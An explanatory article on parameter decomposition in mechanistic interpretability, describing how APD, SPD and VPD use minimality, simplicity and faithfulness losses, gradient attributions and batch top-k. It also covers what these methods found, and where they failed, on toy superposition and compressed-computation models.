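# Minimality losses in parameter decomposition: how APD, SPD and VPD penalise the number of weight components a neural network needs for each input

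## What does it mean for an input to need only a few of a network's weights?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs in terms of parts that a person can study. These methods write a trained network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a sum of pieces, in the hope that each piece has one identifiable function. Infinitely many sums would equal the same weights, so the methods need criteria for choosing among them. The main criterion is minimality, which means that each input should need as few of the pieces as possible. The methods encourage this with a loss, a number that an optimiser reduces by adjusting the pieces.

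Neurons and layers are the obvious parts of a network, but they make poor units of analysis because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations. The most popular alternative, sparse dictionary learning, breaks activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a particular input, into directions of which only a few are active at once. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* for starting from the weights instead. They wrote that sparse dictionary learning leaves significant reconstruction errors and does not appear to settle on one canonical set of units. Training also stores what a network learns in its weights, so they are a natural place to look for it.

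### The weights as one vector

A network stores its weights as a set of matrices, and all their entries can be listed in a single vector. The trained network under study is the target model, and its weights stay fixed throughout. A parameter component is another vector of the same length, and the components together sum to the target model's vector. For example, a network with just the three weights (3, 1, 0.5) could be decomposed into (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5), or into (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.5). Components may overlap, so a weight can be split between them, as the first weight is in the second decomposition.

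Because a component has an entry for every weight, one can load it into the architecture and run it as a network. One can also load the sum of a few components and leave out the rest. Leaving a component out, or scaling it by a factor between 0 and 1, is called an ablation. If ablating a component leaves the output on some input unchanged, then in some sense the network did not need the component for that input.

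Minimality losses assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be spread over many neurons and several layers, but together they should still form one vector in parameter space. Changing the weights along that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, while deleting the vector should not affect the output on any other input.

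In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give two ordinary ways an input can leave some weights unused. The weights may respond only to certain directions in the activations, and the current input may produce no activation along those directions. Or the weights may feed a neuron that stays at zero on this input, so their contribution goes no further. They assume that each input needs only a few of the weights, because a network that used everything on every input would have no separable parts to find.

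Another assumption is that mechanisms combine by addition in parameter space, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. They found that this held approximately in their small test networks, but they regard it as an empirical question for larger ones.

### Three criteria, and what slips through without them

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to meet three criteria. Parameter faithfulness means that the components sum to the target model's weights. Minimality means that the model needs as few components as possible to compute its output on any one input. Simplicity means that each component uses little machinery, which they measure by summing the ranks of its weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can write to. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, is the outer product of two vectors. It reads the activations along one direction and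 writes the result along another.

If components did not have to be simple, the whole network could count as one component. That component would equal the network's weights exactly, and every input would need only one component, the fewest possible, but we would learn nothing about how the network works.

If we instead dropped the minimality requirement, each weight could be its own component. The components would still sum exactly to the network's weights, and each would be simple, because a matrix with one nonzero entry has rank one and sits in one layer. But a single input would need an enormous number of components, and there is evidence that they would mean little individually. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted single weights from small language models, had another language model write a short rule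 for the contexts in which each deletion mattered, and tested the rule on fresh text. In two ordinary networks, only 0.4% and 1.5% of the sampled weights had a rule that passed this test, compared with about 15% and 10% in networks trained so that nearly all weights are zero. The gap is large, though the rules describe when a weight matters without fully explaining what it does, and Heimersheim also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

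Without parameter faithfulness, a decomposition could ignore the target model's weights. It could contain, for every training input, a made-up low-rank component that happens to produce the right output on that input. Each input would then need only one simple component, but the collection would be a lookup table with no relation to how the target model works. Requiring the components to sum to the target model's parameter vector is a weaker safeguard against this than it looks, as a very small example below shows.

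### A model where the right answer seems clear

To test a decomposition method one wants a network whose mechanisms are known beforehand. The standard choice comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is a small network that squeezes a list of features through a narrow layer and tries to recover them on the other side:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x has five entries, one per feature. Most are zero on any given input, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The matrix W has two rows and five columns, so Wx has two entries. Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) expands those two numbers back to five, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

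In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions rather than orthogonal ones. This works when features rarely occur together, because the overlap then causes little interference, which the ReLU can filter out.

In this model each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and after training the five columns often form a regular pentagon in the plane. If the columns have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at strength 1, then WᵀWx has the entries 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, where everything after the first entry is interference. If every entry of b is −0.31, adding b brings the two positive interference terms to zero, the ReLU removes the two negative ones, and the output is 0.69 in the first entry and 0 elsewhere. Setting every column of W except the first to zero changes the entries of WᵀWx to 1,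 0, 0, 0, 0 but leaves the output after b and the ReLU the same, so this input needs only the first column.

So the expected components are the five matrices that each keep one column of W and have zeros everywhere else. They sum to W, each has rank one, and an input needs each of them only when its feature is present. Braun and colleagues treat the constants b as a separate component that is always on, and call the five matrices reasonable candidates for the ground truth. That caution is appropriate because the case for the matrices, though convincing, is an argument from the architecture. Standard matrix factorisations cannot find these five pieces. Singular value decomposition, for example, returns at most as many pieces as the rank of W, which is two.

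### Counting bits

Braun and colleagues derive two of the three criteria, minimality and simplicity, from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. In this case, the description of which components the network used on an input should be as short as possible, on average, over the training data.

Suppose there are C components, and recording how strongly one contributed takes α bits. Recording a strength for every component then takes αC bits per input. If only a few contributed, listing just those takes fewer bits, with α bits for each one's strength and log₂C bits to identify it. With 1,024 components, 5 of them contributing, and α = 8, the full record takes 8,192 bits and the short list takes 5 × (8 + 10) = 90 bits.

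That covers components of rank one. A component of higher rank behaves like several rank-one pieces that always act together, so it needs one identifier but a separate strength for each piece. The cost for an input is then

bits = log₂C × (number of components in use) + α × (total rank of the components in use)

The log₂C term corresponds to minimality and the α term to simplicity. A separate faithfulness loss penalises the difference between the sum of the components and the target weights.

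The constant α controls how finely the network is divided into components. Suppose two rank-one pieces are merged, again with 1,024 components and α = 8. Merging saves one 10-bit identifier on every input that uses both pieces, but adds 8 unnecessary bits, for the strength of the unused piece, on every input that uses only one. Merging therefore reduces the total number of bits if the two pieces are used together often enough, and the larger α is, the more often that must be. At α = 0 merging adds no bits, and the best decomposition is the whole network as a single component.

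We can also use the formula to rank the toy model's trivial decompositions. For an input with one feature present and α = 8, it gives the following values, where lower is better.

| Decomposition of W | Components | In use | Total rank in use | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole of W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16.0 |
| Single columns | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10.3 |
| Single weights | 10 | 2 | 2 | 22.6 |

The columns take fewer bits than the whole of W, but only because features are rare. When two features are present, the columns take 20.6 bits, while the whole of W still takes 16. In a larger version of the model, with 40 features in 10 dimensions, the columns take fewer bits until seven features are present at once.

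Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short account of the computation, and that rank can miss complexity that matters. They know of no principled general measure of how simple a component is.

### "Not needed" has two meanings

The phrase "components in use" has been doing quiet work so far. A single artificial neuron is enough to show the trouble with it. Let its output be

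f = ReLU(θx − 1)

with one weight, θ = 0.5, and take the input x = 1. The output is ReLU(−0.5) = 0. Now split the weight into two components, A = 2 and B = −1.5, which sum to 0.5 as they should.

| Components kept | Effective weight | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 1 |
| B only | −1.5 | 0 |

Removing both components at once leaves the output at 0, which suggests that this input needs neither, but removing B alone raises the output to 1. This is because A on its own would push the neuron over its threshold, and B keeps it below. Even reducing B to half strength raises the output to 0.25.

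Braun and colleagues distinguish a loose and a strict definition of an inactive component. Under the loose definition, components are inactive if removing all of them together leaves the output unchanged. Under the strict definition, the output must stay unchanged when any combination of them is removed, wholly or in part. The loose definition allows both A and B to count as inactive. Under the strict definition, A is inactive because the output is 0 at any strength of A as long as B is kept whole, but B has to stay. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more symmetrical case, in which two components can be removed together but neither can be removed alone. The strict definition then counts both as important.

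The strict requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness, is that every set of components containing the important ones must reproduce the target model's output. This rules out the lookup table. Its made-up components do not sum to the target weights, but one can add a last component equal to the difference and declare it inactive on every input. The lookup table then satisfies parameter faithfulness. It also satisfies the loose definition, because each input runs correctly on its own made-up component alone. The strict definition also requires the right output when any of the other components are put back, and unrelated components will generally change the output.

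The strict definition also makes it possible to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the network. If one set of components explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second input, the two sets together still give approximately the right output on both.

Checking that components are inactive takes a lot of computation. With 20 supposedly inactive components, there are already about a million combinations to check on each input, before counting partial removals. No method checks them all. Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) at Apollo Research in January 2025. It estimates each component's effect from derivatives. In June 2025, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), replaced that estimate with a trained predictor and random ablations, and replaced APD's full-size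 components with rank-one pieces of single matrices. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* introduced AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which adds ablations chosen to do the most damage. The web version, by Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), appeared on the website of the company Goodfire on 5 May 2026, and the arXiv version followed that October. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey helped develop all three methods.

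## How does APD estimate which components matter for an input?

At every training step, APD must identify the components that the target model needed for the current inputs. Doing this exactly is infeasible because the strict definition requires running the model for every combination of ablated components, and these runs would have to be repeated at each step as the optimiser changes the components. Braun and colleagues therefore estimate each component's effect from derivatives, a technique called gradient attribution.

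### A derivative in place of an ablation

A derivative gives the rate at which an output changes when one weight changes slightly. Removing a component changes many weights at once, each by the component's entry for that weight. If the network responded to this change in a straight line, the size of the change in an output would be the sum, over all weights, of the derivative times the entry. APD uses this sum as its estimate. For an input x, the procedure has four steps:

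1. Run the target model once on x to get its outputs.
2. For each output, run one backward pass, which gives the derivative of that output with respect to every weight.
3. For each component and each output, multiply every derivative by the component's entry for the same weight, and add up the products.
4. For each component, square these sums, average them over the outputs, and take the square root.

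As formulas, steps 3 and 4 are

a_{c,o}(x) = Σ_{l,i,j} (∂f_o(x)/∂θ_{l,i,j}) · P_{c,l,i,j}

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) · Σ_o a_{c,o}(x)² )

Here f_o(x) is output o of the target model, and d is the number of outputs. The weight in row i and column j of weight matrix l is θ_{l,i,j}, and P_{c,l,i,j} is component c's entry for that weight. The inner product a_{c,o}(x) estimates how much component c affects output o, and A_c(x) is the component's attribution. Without the squares, a component that raised one output and lowered another by the same amount would have an attribution of zero.

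In the toy model with five features, the formula gives the right component the highest score but overstates its effect. When only the first feature is present, the output is 0.69 in the first entry and 0 elsewhere. The ReLU sets the other four outputs to zero, so their derivatives are zero. The first output depends on the first column of W twice, since W appears twice in WᵀWx, and its derivative with respect to that column is twice the column. The other four components therefore score 0, while for the component that holds the first column, the inner product is 2 and the attribution is √(4/5) = 0.89. Removing that component lowers the first output by only 0.69, which is 0.31 on the same root-mean-square scale.

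An exaggeration like this does little harm in APD as long as the components are ranked correctly, because the next step keeps only the highest-scoring ones.

### One backward pass per output

Scoring the components takes one backward pass for each of the model's outputs. All components share these passes, so extra components add only inner products. The toy model has five outputs, so it needs five passes. A language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, scoring the components on one prediction would take 50,277 passes.

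The gradient of the divergence between the model's original output and its output after an ablation can't be used to compute attributions, although differentiating a single number like this would take less computation. The divergence is zero when nothing is ablated and can never be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where every derivative is zero. Every component would therefore get an attribution of zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) explains this problem for a closely related method.

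Braun and colleagues suggest that stochastic-source techniques might one day reduce the computation to one backward pass. In their basic form, these techniques give each output a random sign, +1 or −1, and differentiate the signed sum of all outputs. The inner product of this gradient with component c is the signed sum of the a_{c,o}. The square of that inner product is correct on average, because the cross terms between different outputs are positive as often as negative. But with many outputs of similar size, the standard deviation of a single draw is about 1.4 times the quantity it estimates, so a reliable score needs an average over many draws.

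### When the derivative is zero

The artificial neuron f = ReLU(θx − 1), with θ = 0.5 and x = 1, shows a more serious problem than cost. Its weight is the sum of component A = 2 and component B = −1.5. The ReLU receives −0.5, so it is off, and the derivative of the output with respect to θ is 0. With a single output, the attribution is just the absolute value of derivative times component:

- attribution of A = |0 × 2| = 0
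- attribution of B = |0 × (−1.5)| = 0

Yet removing B alone changes the output from 0 to 1. The size of the components makes no difference, and A = 200 with B = −199.5 would also give two zeros. Braun and colleagues use attributions to approximate the strict definition of inactivity, but the two zeros here meet only the loose definition.

Near a threshold, attribution can also overestimate a component's effect. If θ is 1.1, the neuron is barely on, with an output of 0.1. A component of size 1 then has an attribution of 1, although removing it lowers the output by only 0.1.

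Language models have a smoother version of the same problem in their attention heads, which use a softmax function to set how much attention each earlier token gets. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and one token's score is 8 higher than the other's. That token gets 99.97% of the attention, and small changes to its score have almost no effect. Removing a component that contributes 10 to this difference changes it to −2 and reduces the token's share to 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points. Estimating the drop from the derivative gives only about a third of a percentage point.

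Cancellation can also hide an effect. A part of a network may raise an output by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the linear approximation overstates the second path by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, 20 times too small.

### How accurate are such estimates in practice?

Most of the evidence on how accurate derivative-based estimates are comes from work on activations. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation with its value from a different input and measures how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change from derivatives, much as APD does for weights, and researchers can compare the estimate with the measured change.

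Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to rank the connections inside small language models on three tasks for which earlier researchers had already worked out which connections matter. The ranking recovered those connections better overall than an established method based on real patching, although that method did better on one task. The individual estimates were much less accurate. On the task where Syed and colleagues compared them with the true effects, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance, and the best-fitting line suggested that they were about twice as large as the true effects.

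A larger study by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), *AtP*, covered the Pythia family of language models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the parts with the largest effects, and attribution patching needed fewer than every alternative they tried. But it ranked some important parts far too low. They traced these errors to saturated attention and to cancellation between direct and indirect effects. To correct for saturated attention, they recomputed the softmax exactly and used derivatives only for what follows it, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To correct for cancellation, they blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass for each layer.

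Kramár and colleagues are less concerned about parts whose scores are too high, because a researcher can test the top-scoring parts with actual patching and discard the false positives. APD does not check individual components this way.

Newer evaluations are mixed. In *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that attribution methods and methods that optimise masks did best at locating the parts of a model that a task depends on. This supports using attribution to rank parts, but doesn't show how accurate any single score is. Zhang and Wang (2026) measured that accuracy on 14 combinations of model and task in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. For the five parts with the largest true effects, the average error of the estimates was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. They also tried a correction that uses second derivatives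 to account for some of the curvature that a straight line ignores. The table gives five of their results.

| Model and task | Derivative only | With correction | Correction in five small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
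| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction nearly removes the error in the first row, increases it in the third when applied in one step, and hardly helps with facts. It would not help with the artificial neuron either, because the second derivative of an inactive ReLU is also zero. Errors of this size can also change the ranking. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect but ranked 27th by attribution, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

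Attribution patching's error doesn't seem to come from a single layer that could be fixed. Zhang and Wang found that most of it came from the way the rest of the network responds to a change, and that curvature at the changed part predicted almost none of it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Small fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation, an operation that rescales activations throughout a transformer. Attribution patching was no more accurate on that model, although layer normalisation had been an obvious possible cause of the error.

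The errors appear to be systematic. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found in a GPT-2 example that four parts of the model accounted for 80% of the total error, and that each part's error tended to be similar across prompts. If APD's errors behave the same way, training on more data will not average them out. Reliability also varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tested two models that control robots and found that estimated effects closely tracked real effects in only one of them.

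All of these studies changed activations, whereas APD removes weights. The nearest test of APD's formula comes from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They set random groups of convolution filters, or of rows of weight matrices, to zero in three image classifiers and tried to predict the change in the output. One of their predictors multiplied the derivative by the weights to be removed, as APD does for a single output. Their own method fitted a linear regression to between 50,000 and 200,000 real ablations per image. The regression predicted new ablations better than the derivative and three other baselines in all three classifiers. It should predict better with that much data about the same image, so the result is stronger evidence of how much a method can gain by learning from ablations than of how bad the derivative is.

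### What a wrong score does to training

APD uses attribution scores to choose which components to train, so a wrong score affects training, whereas in attribution patching it misleads a researcher without changing the network. APD sums the top-scoring components and trains the sum to reproduce the target model's output. If a component that the input needs scores too low, it is left out of the sum, and the optimiser adjusts the selected components to compensate. Braun and colleagues expect this training to raise the selected components' attributions, so an early mistake could reinforce itself.

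The attribution scores seem to have been good enough in the small networks that Braun and colleagues tested. In one of them, they removed random combinations of the components that APD had classed as inactive, and the output did not change substantially. They still name the attributions as a possible reason why APD is not robust, and they warn that derivatives become unreliable when a softmax saturates. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call gradient attributions "often poor approximations of ground-truth causal importance", citing Syed and colleagues. They add that attribution methods sometimes fail basic sanity checks, citing a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues. That paper is about saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that a classifier responds to, so it is weaker evidence about weights than the patching studies are.

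Braun and colleagues propose integrated gradients as one remedy. This method averages the derivative along a path from the ablated network to the full one. For component B of the artificial neuron, the path runs from θ = 2, where B is absent, to θ = 0.5. The derivative is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by B gives 2/3 × (−1.5) = −1, B's exact effect on the output.

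But this method needs a separate path for every component, which takes a lot of compute even for a one-time analysis. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten-step paths for every attention head in a language model with 8 billion parameters would take about 25 GPU-days per task. APD would have to recompute its scores at every training step. A variant that takes less compute scales all the weights up from zero together, so the components share one path. In this example, θ then runs from 0 to 0.5 and the neuron stays off, so both components score zero again.

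Braun and colleagues also suggest learning a mask for each component on each input during training, which is close to what SPD does.

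## How does APD's minimality loss work, and why was it hard to tune?

APD fixes the number of components used for each input in advance, and its minimality loss measures how well the network runs on that many components. The loss does not penalise the number itself, even though the description-length formula increases with every component an input uses.

Braun and colleagues could not directly minimise the number of components needed for each input because this count takes only whole values. A slight change to a component almost never changes the count, so its derivative is almost always zero and can't guide an optimiser. They tried two substitutes. The first, used in an early version of APD, raised each attribution to a power of at most 1 and penalised the sum, which favours a few large attributions over many small ones. It worked less well than the second, called top-k, but they did not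 identify why or explore the first thoroughly. All their published experiments use top-k.

### Matching the output on a budget

Once every component has an attribution for an input x, the rest of the step goes as follows:

1. Keep the k components with the highest attributions.
2. Add them up to get a single weight vector, κ(x).
3. Run the network on x with κ(x) as its weights.
4. Measure how far the output is from the target model's output, and adjust the kept components to reduce that distance.

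As formulas, this is

κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) · P_c

L_minimality(x) = D( f(x | θ*), f(x | κ(x)) )

where s_c(x) is 1 for a kept component and 0 for the others, and θ* is the target model's weight vector. D is a measure of distance, such as the mean squared error.

APD's minimality loss is a reconstruction loss, and it does not fall further when an input needs fewer than k components. If k is 5, a decomposition that needs five components for an input and one that needs two can both reach zero loss. The loss favours using few components only because k is set to a small number. If k is too small, the loss can't reach zero unless some components implement more than one mechanism. Choosing k therefore requires a good idea of how many mechanisms an input uses, which is one of the things a decomposition is supposed to reveal.

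### One budget for a whole batch

Different inputs need different numbers of components. In the toy model with five features, each feature is present with probability 0.05, so 77% of inputs contain no features. A separate budget of one component per input would give each of these inputs a component it does not need.

APD uses batch top-k instead, a technique from sparse dictionary learning. It ranks the attributions across a whole batch of inputs and keeps the highest, up to k times the number of inputs. Suppose k = 1 and a batch has four inputs, with 2, 1, 0 and 1 features present. Ordinary top-k would keep one component for each input, which is too few for the first and too many for the third. Batch top-k also keeps four in total, but can divide them as 2, 1, 0 and 1. It also allows k to be a fraction. For the five-feature model, Braun and colleagues set k to 0.211, which allowed 432 components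 in total for each batch of 2,048 inputs.

Much of the difficulty in tuning k arises because the total for each batch is still fixed, while the number of features in a batch varies. If the next four inputs contain five features between them, APD keeps one component too few, and if they contain three, it keeps one that no input needs.

### Matching activations inside the network

A sum of selected components could produce the target model's output while using different neurons than the target model does, particularly since the attributions that select the components are imperfect. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the selected components to also reproduce some of the target model's hidden activations. They expected this to help with deeper networks too, because APD can then match the target layer by layer.

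The choice of which activations to match matters. In the pentagon example, when only the first feature is present, keeping just the first column of W changes the values before the ReLU but not the output. A loss that compared the values before the ReLU would penalise the correct decomposition for leaving out interference that the ReLU removes. In their larger toy models, Braun and colleagues compared activations after the ReLU, but they say that finding a principled rule for this choice is an open problem.

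### The simplicity loss

A single component containing the whole network would satisfy even the strictest limit on how many components an input can use, so APD also needs a simplicity loss, which is a proxy for the total rank of those in use.

A component contains one matrix for each weight matrix in the network. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another, and its singular values are the sizes of those pieces. Its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Since this is another count without a useful derivative, APD uses the Schatten-p penalty, a sum of powers of the singular values:

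L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_{l,m} (λ_{c,l,m})^p

Here λ_{c,l,m} is the m-th singular value of component c's matrix in layer l, and p is at most 1. The factor s_c(x) restricts the penalty to the components APD selected for the input x.

As p approaches 0, the penalty approaches the rank. But the experiments used p = 0.9 or p = 1, where the penalty depends mostly on size. A matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.1 has rank two, but its penalty at p = 0.9 is only 1.13. Halving both values leaves the rank at two but lowers the penalty by 46%.

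Computing singular values for every component at every step would take too long. Braun and colleagues instead store each matrix as a sum of outer products of vector pairs, and use the product of the two vectors' lengths in each pair in place of a singular value. Minimising the penalty pushes these vectors towards the true singular vectors.

The full loss adds the three parts together, with β and α setting the weights of the last two:

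L = L_faithfulness + β · L_minimality + α · L_simplicity

A larger α favours smaller, lower-rank components, even if the selected ones then reproduce the output less accurately.

### What APD found in three toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on superposition models of two sizes, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. For each column of W, they found the component whose corresponding column pointed in the most similar direction, and compared the two columns' directions and lengths. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.998 in the small model and 0.996 in the larger one. However, the components' columns were too short, averaging 0.893 times the true length in the small model and 0.935 times in the larger one.

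The small model was also hard to train. To get these results, Braun and colleagues had to compute the attributions on the network assembled from the components instead of on the target model. This change did not help in their other experiments. They suspect the cause was the large interference between five features in only two dimensions.

The next test was "compressed computation", in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons. The target model has 100 inputs. Each is nonzero with probability 0.01, and nonzero inputs lie between −1 and 1. For each input x_i, the model should output x_i + ReLU(x_i). A connection that bypasses the neurons supplies the x_i term, so the 50 neurons must compute 100 ReLU functions. If each neuron computed only one function, half of the functions would be left out. The trained network does better by spreading each function over several neurons,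 but its outputs are not exact. In one example, an input of 1 gives about 1.6 instead of 2.

APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component used largely the same neurons as the target model did for that function. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. When a single input was active, removing unrelated components barely changed the output, whereas removing the component for that input's function caused a large error. But when they repeated the test on the training distribution, the errors from removing supposedly unrelated components formed a low cluster and a high one. The high cluster came from components that also carried part of a second function, so removing one of them caused large errors whenever the second function's input was active.

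The last toy model performs the same task with its 50 neurons split between two layers. An APD component has an entry for every weight, so one component can hold a function that spans both layers. APD again found components that matched the target model's functions, but it made more errors than on the one-layer model. In particular, more components represented two functions.

### Too large a budget splits functions, too small a budget merges them

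The compressed computation model has 100 functions, each active with probability 0.01, so it needs about one component per input on average. But 37% of inputs use no functions, 37% use one, and 26% use two or more. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28 so that hardly any batch would contain more active functions than the number of components allowed for that batch.

In nearly every batch, the budget therefore allows more components than the inputs need. APD still has to select the full number, and it learned to split some functions across several components. Braun and colleagues showed this by testing inputs with one active function. The error was low for all 100 functions with the usual budget, but it was large for a sizeable minority of them when exactly one component was allowed per input.

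Some of this surplus may have been avoidable. The APD paper explains its choice of k using batches of 256 inputs, where a budget of 327 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the average demand of 256. But its training details give a batch size of 2,048. Demand varies proportionally less in a larger batch, so a k of about 1.1 would have given the same margin in standard deviations.

Lowering k to 1 reduced the splitting but produced more components that fully represented two functions. With k at 1, nearly half of all batches contain more active functions than the budget allows. A component that holds two functions can then cover both with one place in the budget. The merged component has a higher rank, so the simplicity loss rises, but the minimality loss can fall by more. When Apollo Research (2025) announced the method, it also said it suspected that top-k caused this mixing.

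In the two-layer model, Braun and colleagues largely solved the problem by limiting each component to rank one in each weight matrix. Such a component cannot fully represent two functions, so k can be lower without causing merging. Splitting almost disappeared even though k stayed at 1.28. This suggests that the fixed budget does the most harm when components can have any rank.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) introduces a method that also uses batch top-k but reconstructs gradients instead of outputs. The method takes the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the difference between the model's outputs on one input and on another chosen at random. It then learns low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which should add up to approximately this gradient. The directions do not have to sum to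 the target model's weights, and training involves no ablations. Chrisman and colleagues kept the top 10% of scores in every experiment. The reconstruction error was 19%, 6.4% and 32% in three toy models, 40% for an attention block of a small language model, and 23% for a block of an image classifier. The 32% error came from a network that squares five numbers. With five directions, keeping 10% of scores allows an average of half a direction per input, and Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of the error to this. The method still found one direction for each of the five squares, so a poor choice of k can make the reconstruction worse without preventing the method from finding the mechanisms.

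### What happens to the components that APD leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues point out in the SPD paper that top-k lets gradients reach only the selected components, so APD has difficulty correcting a wrong selection.

For an unselected component, s_c(x) is 0, so it drops out of both the minimality loss and the simplicity loss for that input. The faithfulness loss still applies, but it depends only on the sum of all components, so its gradient with respect to the entries is the same for every component. It can correct the sum, but it doesn't indicate which component should take on which function. If an important component has too low an attribution on some input, no term in the loss for that input directly identifies the mistake. The component can only improve through other inputs on which APD selects it.

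This may also be why components "die" during training, meaning that APD doesn't select them for any input in the training data. Braun and colleagues allowed for this by starting with spare components, using 50 for the 40-feature model, 130 for the one-layer model with 100 functions, and 200 for the two-layer version.

Bushnaq and colleagues also blame sudden changes in which components are selected. If one place remains in the budget and two components have attributions of 0.50 and 0.49, a tiny update can reverse their order. A different component then enters the sum, and the output may jump even though the weights have hardly changed. The gradient doesn't account for this jump because it is computed with the selection held fixed.

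These explanations are plausible, but Bushnaq and colleagues offer them as hypotheses. SPD removed top-k, the simplicity loss and gradient attributions all at once, so its better results do not show how much each contributed to APD's instability.

### Why the components came out too small

A small example shows how a penalty on size causes shrinkage. Suppose a component should have size 1, and the loss for size s is

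(1 − s)² + 0.2s

The squared term represents faithfulness, and 0.2s is a simplicity penalty with p = 1. The loss is 0.20 at s = 1, but it reaches its minimum of 0.19 at s = 0.9. Giving the faithfulness term more weight moves the best size closer to 1, but the best size never reaches 1.

APD has many components, so when one is too small, others can make up the difference. This seems to have happened in the superposition models. The best-matching columns were 7% to 11% too short, yet Braun and colleagues found that the components still summed to W, so the missing length must have been in other components. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as a conflict between the simplicity and faithfulness losses. The penalty shrinks a component even when it points in the right direction, and other components then have to compensate with weights from outside their own mechanism.

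Braun and colleagues had suggested a somewhat different conflict, between simplicity and minimality. They thought the selected components also learn to reproduce the interference in the target model's output, by taking on small amounts of one another's columns. For the compressed computation model, they attributed much of the shrinkage to the surplus budget, because splitting a function among several components leaves less of it in each. They did not test these explanations separately. SPD has no simplicity loss, and its length ratios on the same superposition models were close to 1. This is consistent with the simplicity penalty causing the shrinkage, but does not rule out other causes.

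The forum post *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps* identifies the penalty's dependence on scale as a problem. It applies APD to the identity matrix, a very simple target, and reports that APD seems to behave better in some circumstances with a scale-invariant simplicity loss. Shrinking a whole component by a constant factor does not reduce such a loss. The post also recommends adding a small constant when computing the Schatten penalty, because the gradient can become extremely large near zero.

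### How narrow was the range of working settings?

APD was most fragile on a fourth network, whose weights Braun and colleagues set by hand. The network approximates four trigonometric functions, using ten neurons for each, and a separate control input switches each function on or off. No neuron serves two functions, so the correct decomposition is unusually clear. But small changes to APD's settings produced very different results. Braun and colleagues describe the example they show as "cherry-picked" from many runs, and even there, some components contain weights that do not exist in the target model, while others are missing weights that ended up in a neighbouring component.

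They give two possible reasons: the network was built by hand instead of trained, and the simplicity loss treats layers unequally. A mechanism spread over two layers has a total rank of at least two, whereas a mechanism within one layer can have rank one, so the loss may penalise a component too heavily for having a few weights in a separate layer.

The settings differed considerably between experiments, as the table shows. "Average in use" is the average number of features or functions present in an input, calculated from their probabilities. The last four columns give the weights of the three losses and the power p in the simplicity loss.

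| Target model | Average in use | k | Faithfulness | Minimality | Simplicity | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.25 | 0.211 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Compressed computation, two layers | 1 | 1.28 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Hand-built network | 0.2 | 0.2217 | 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

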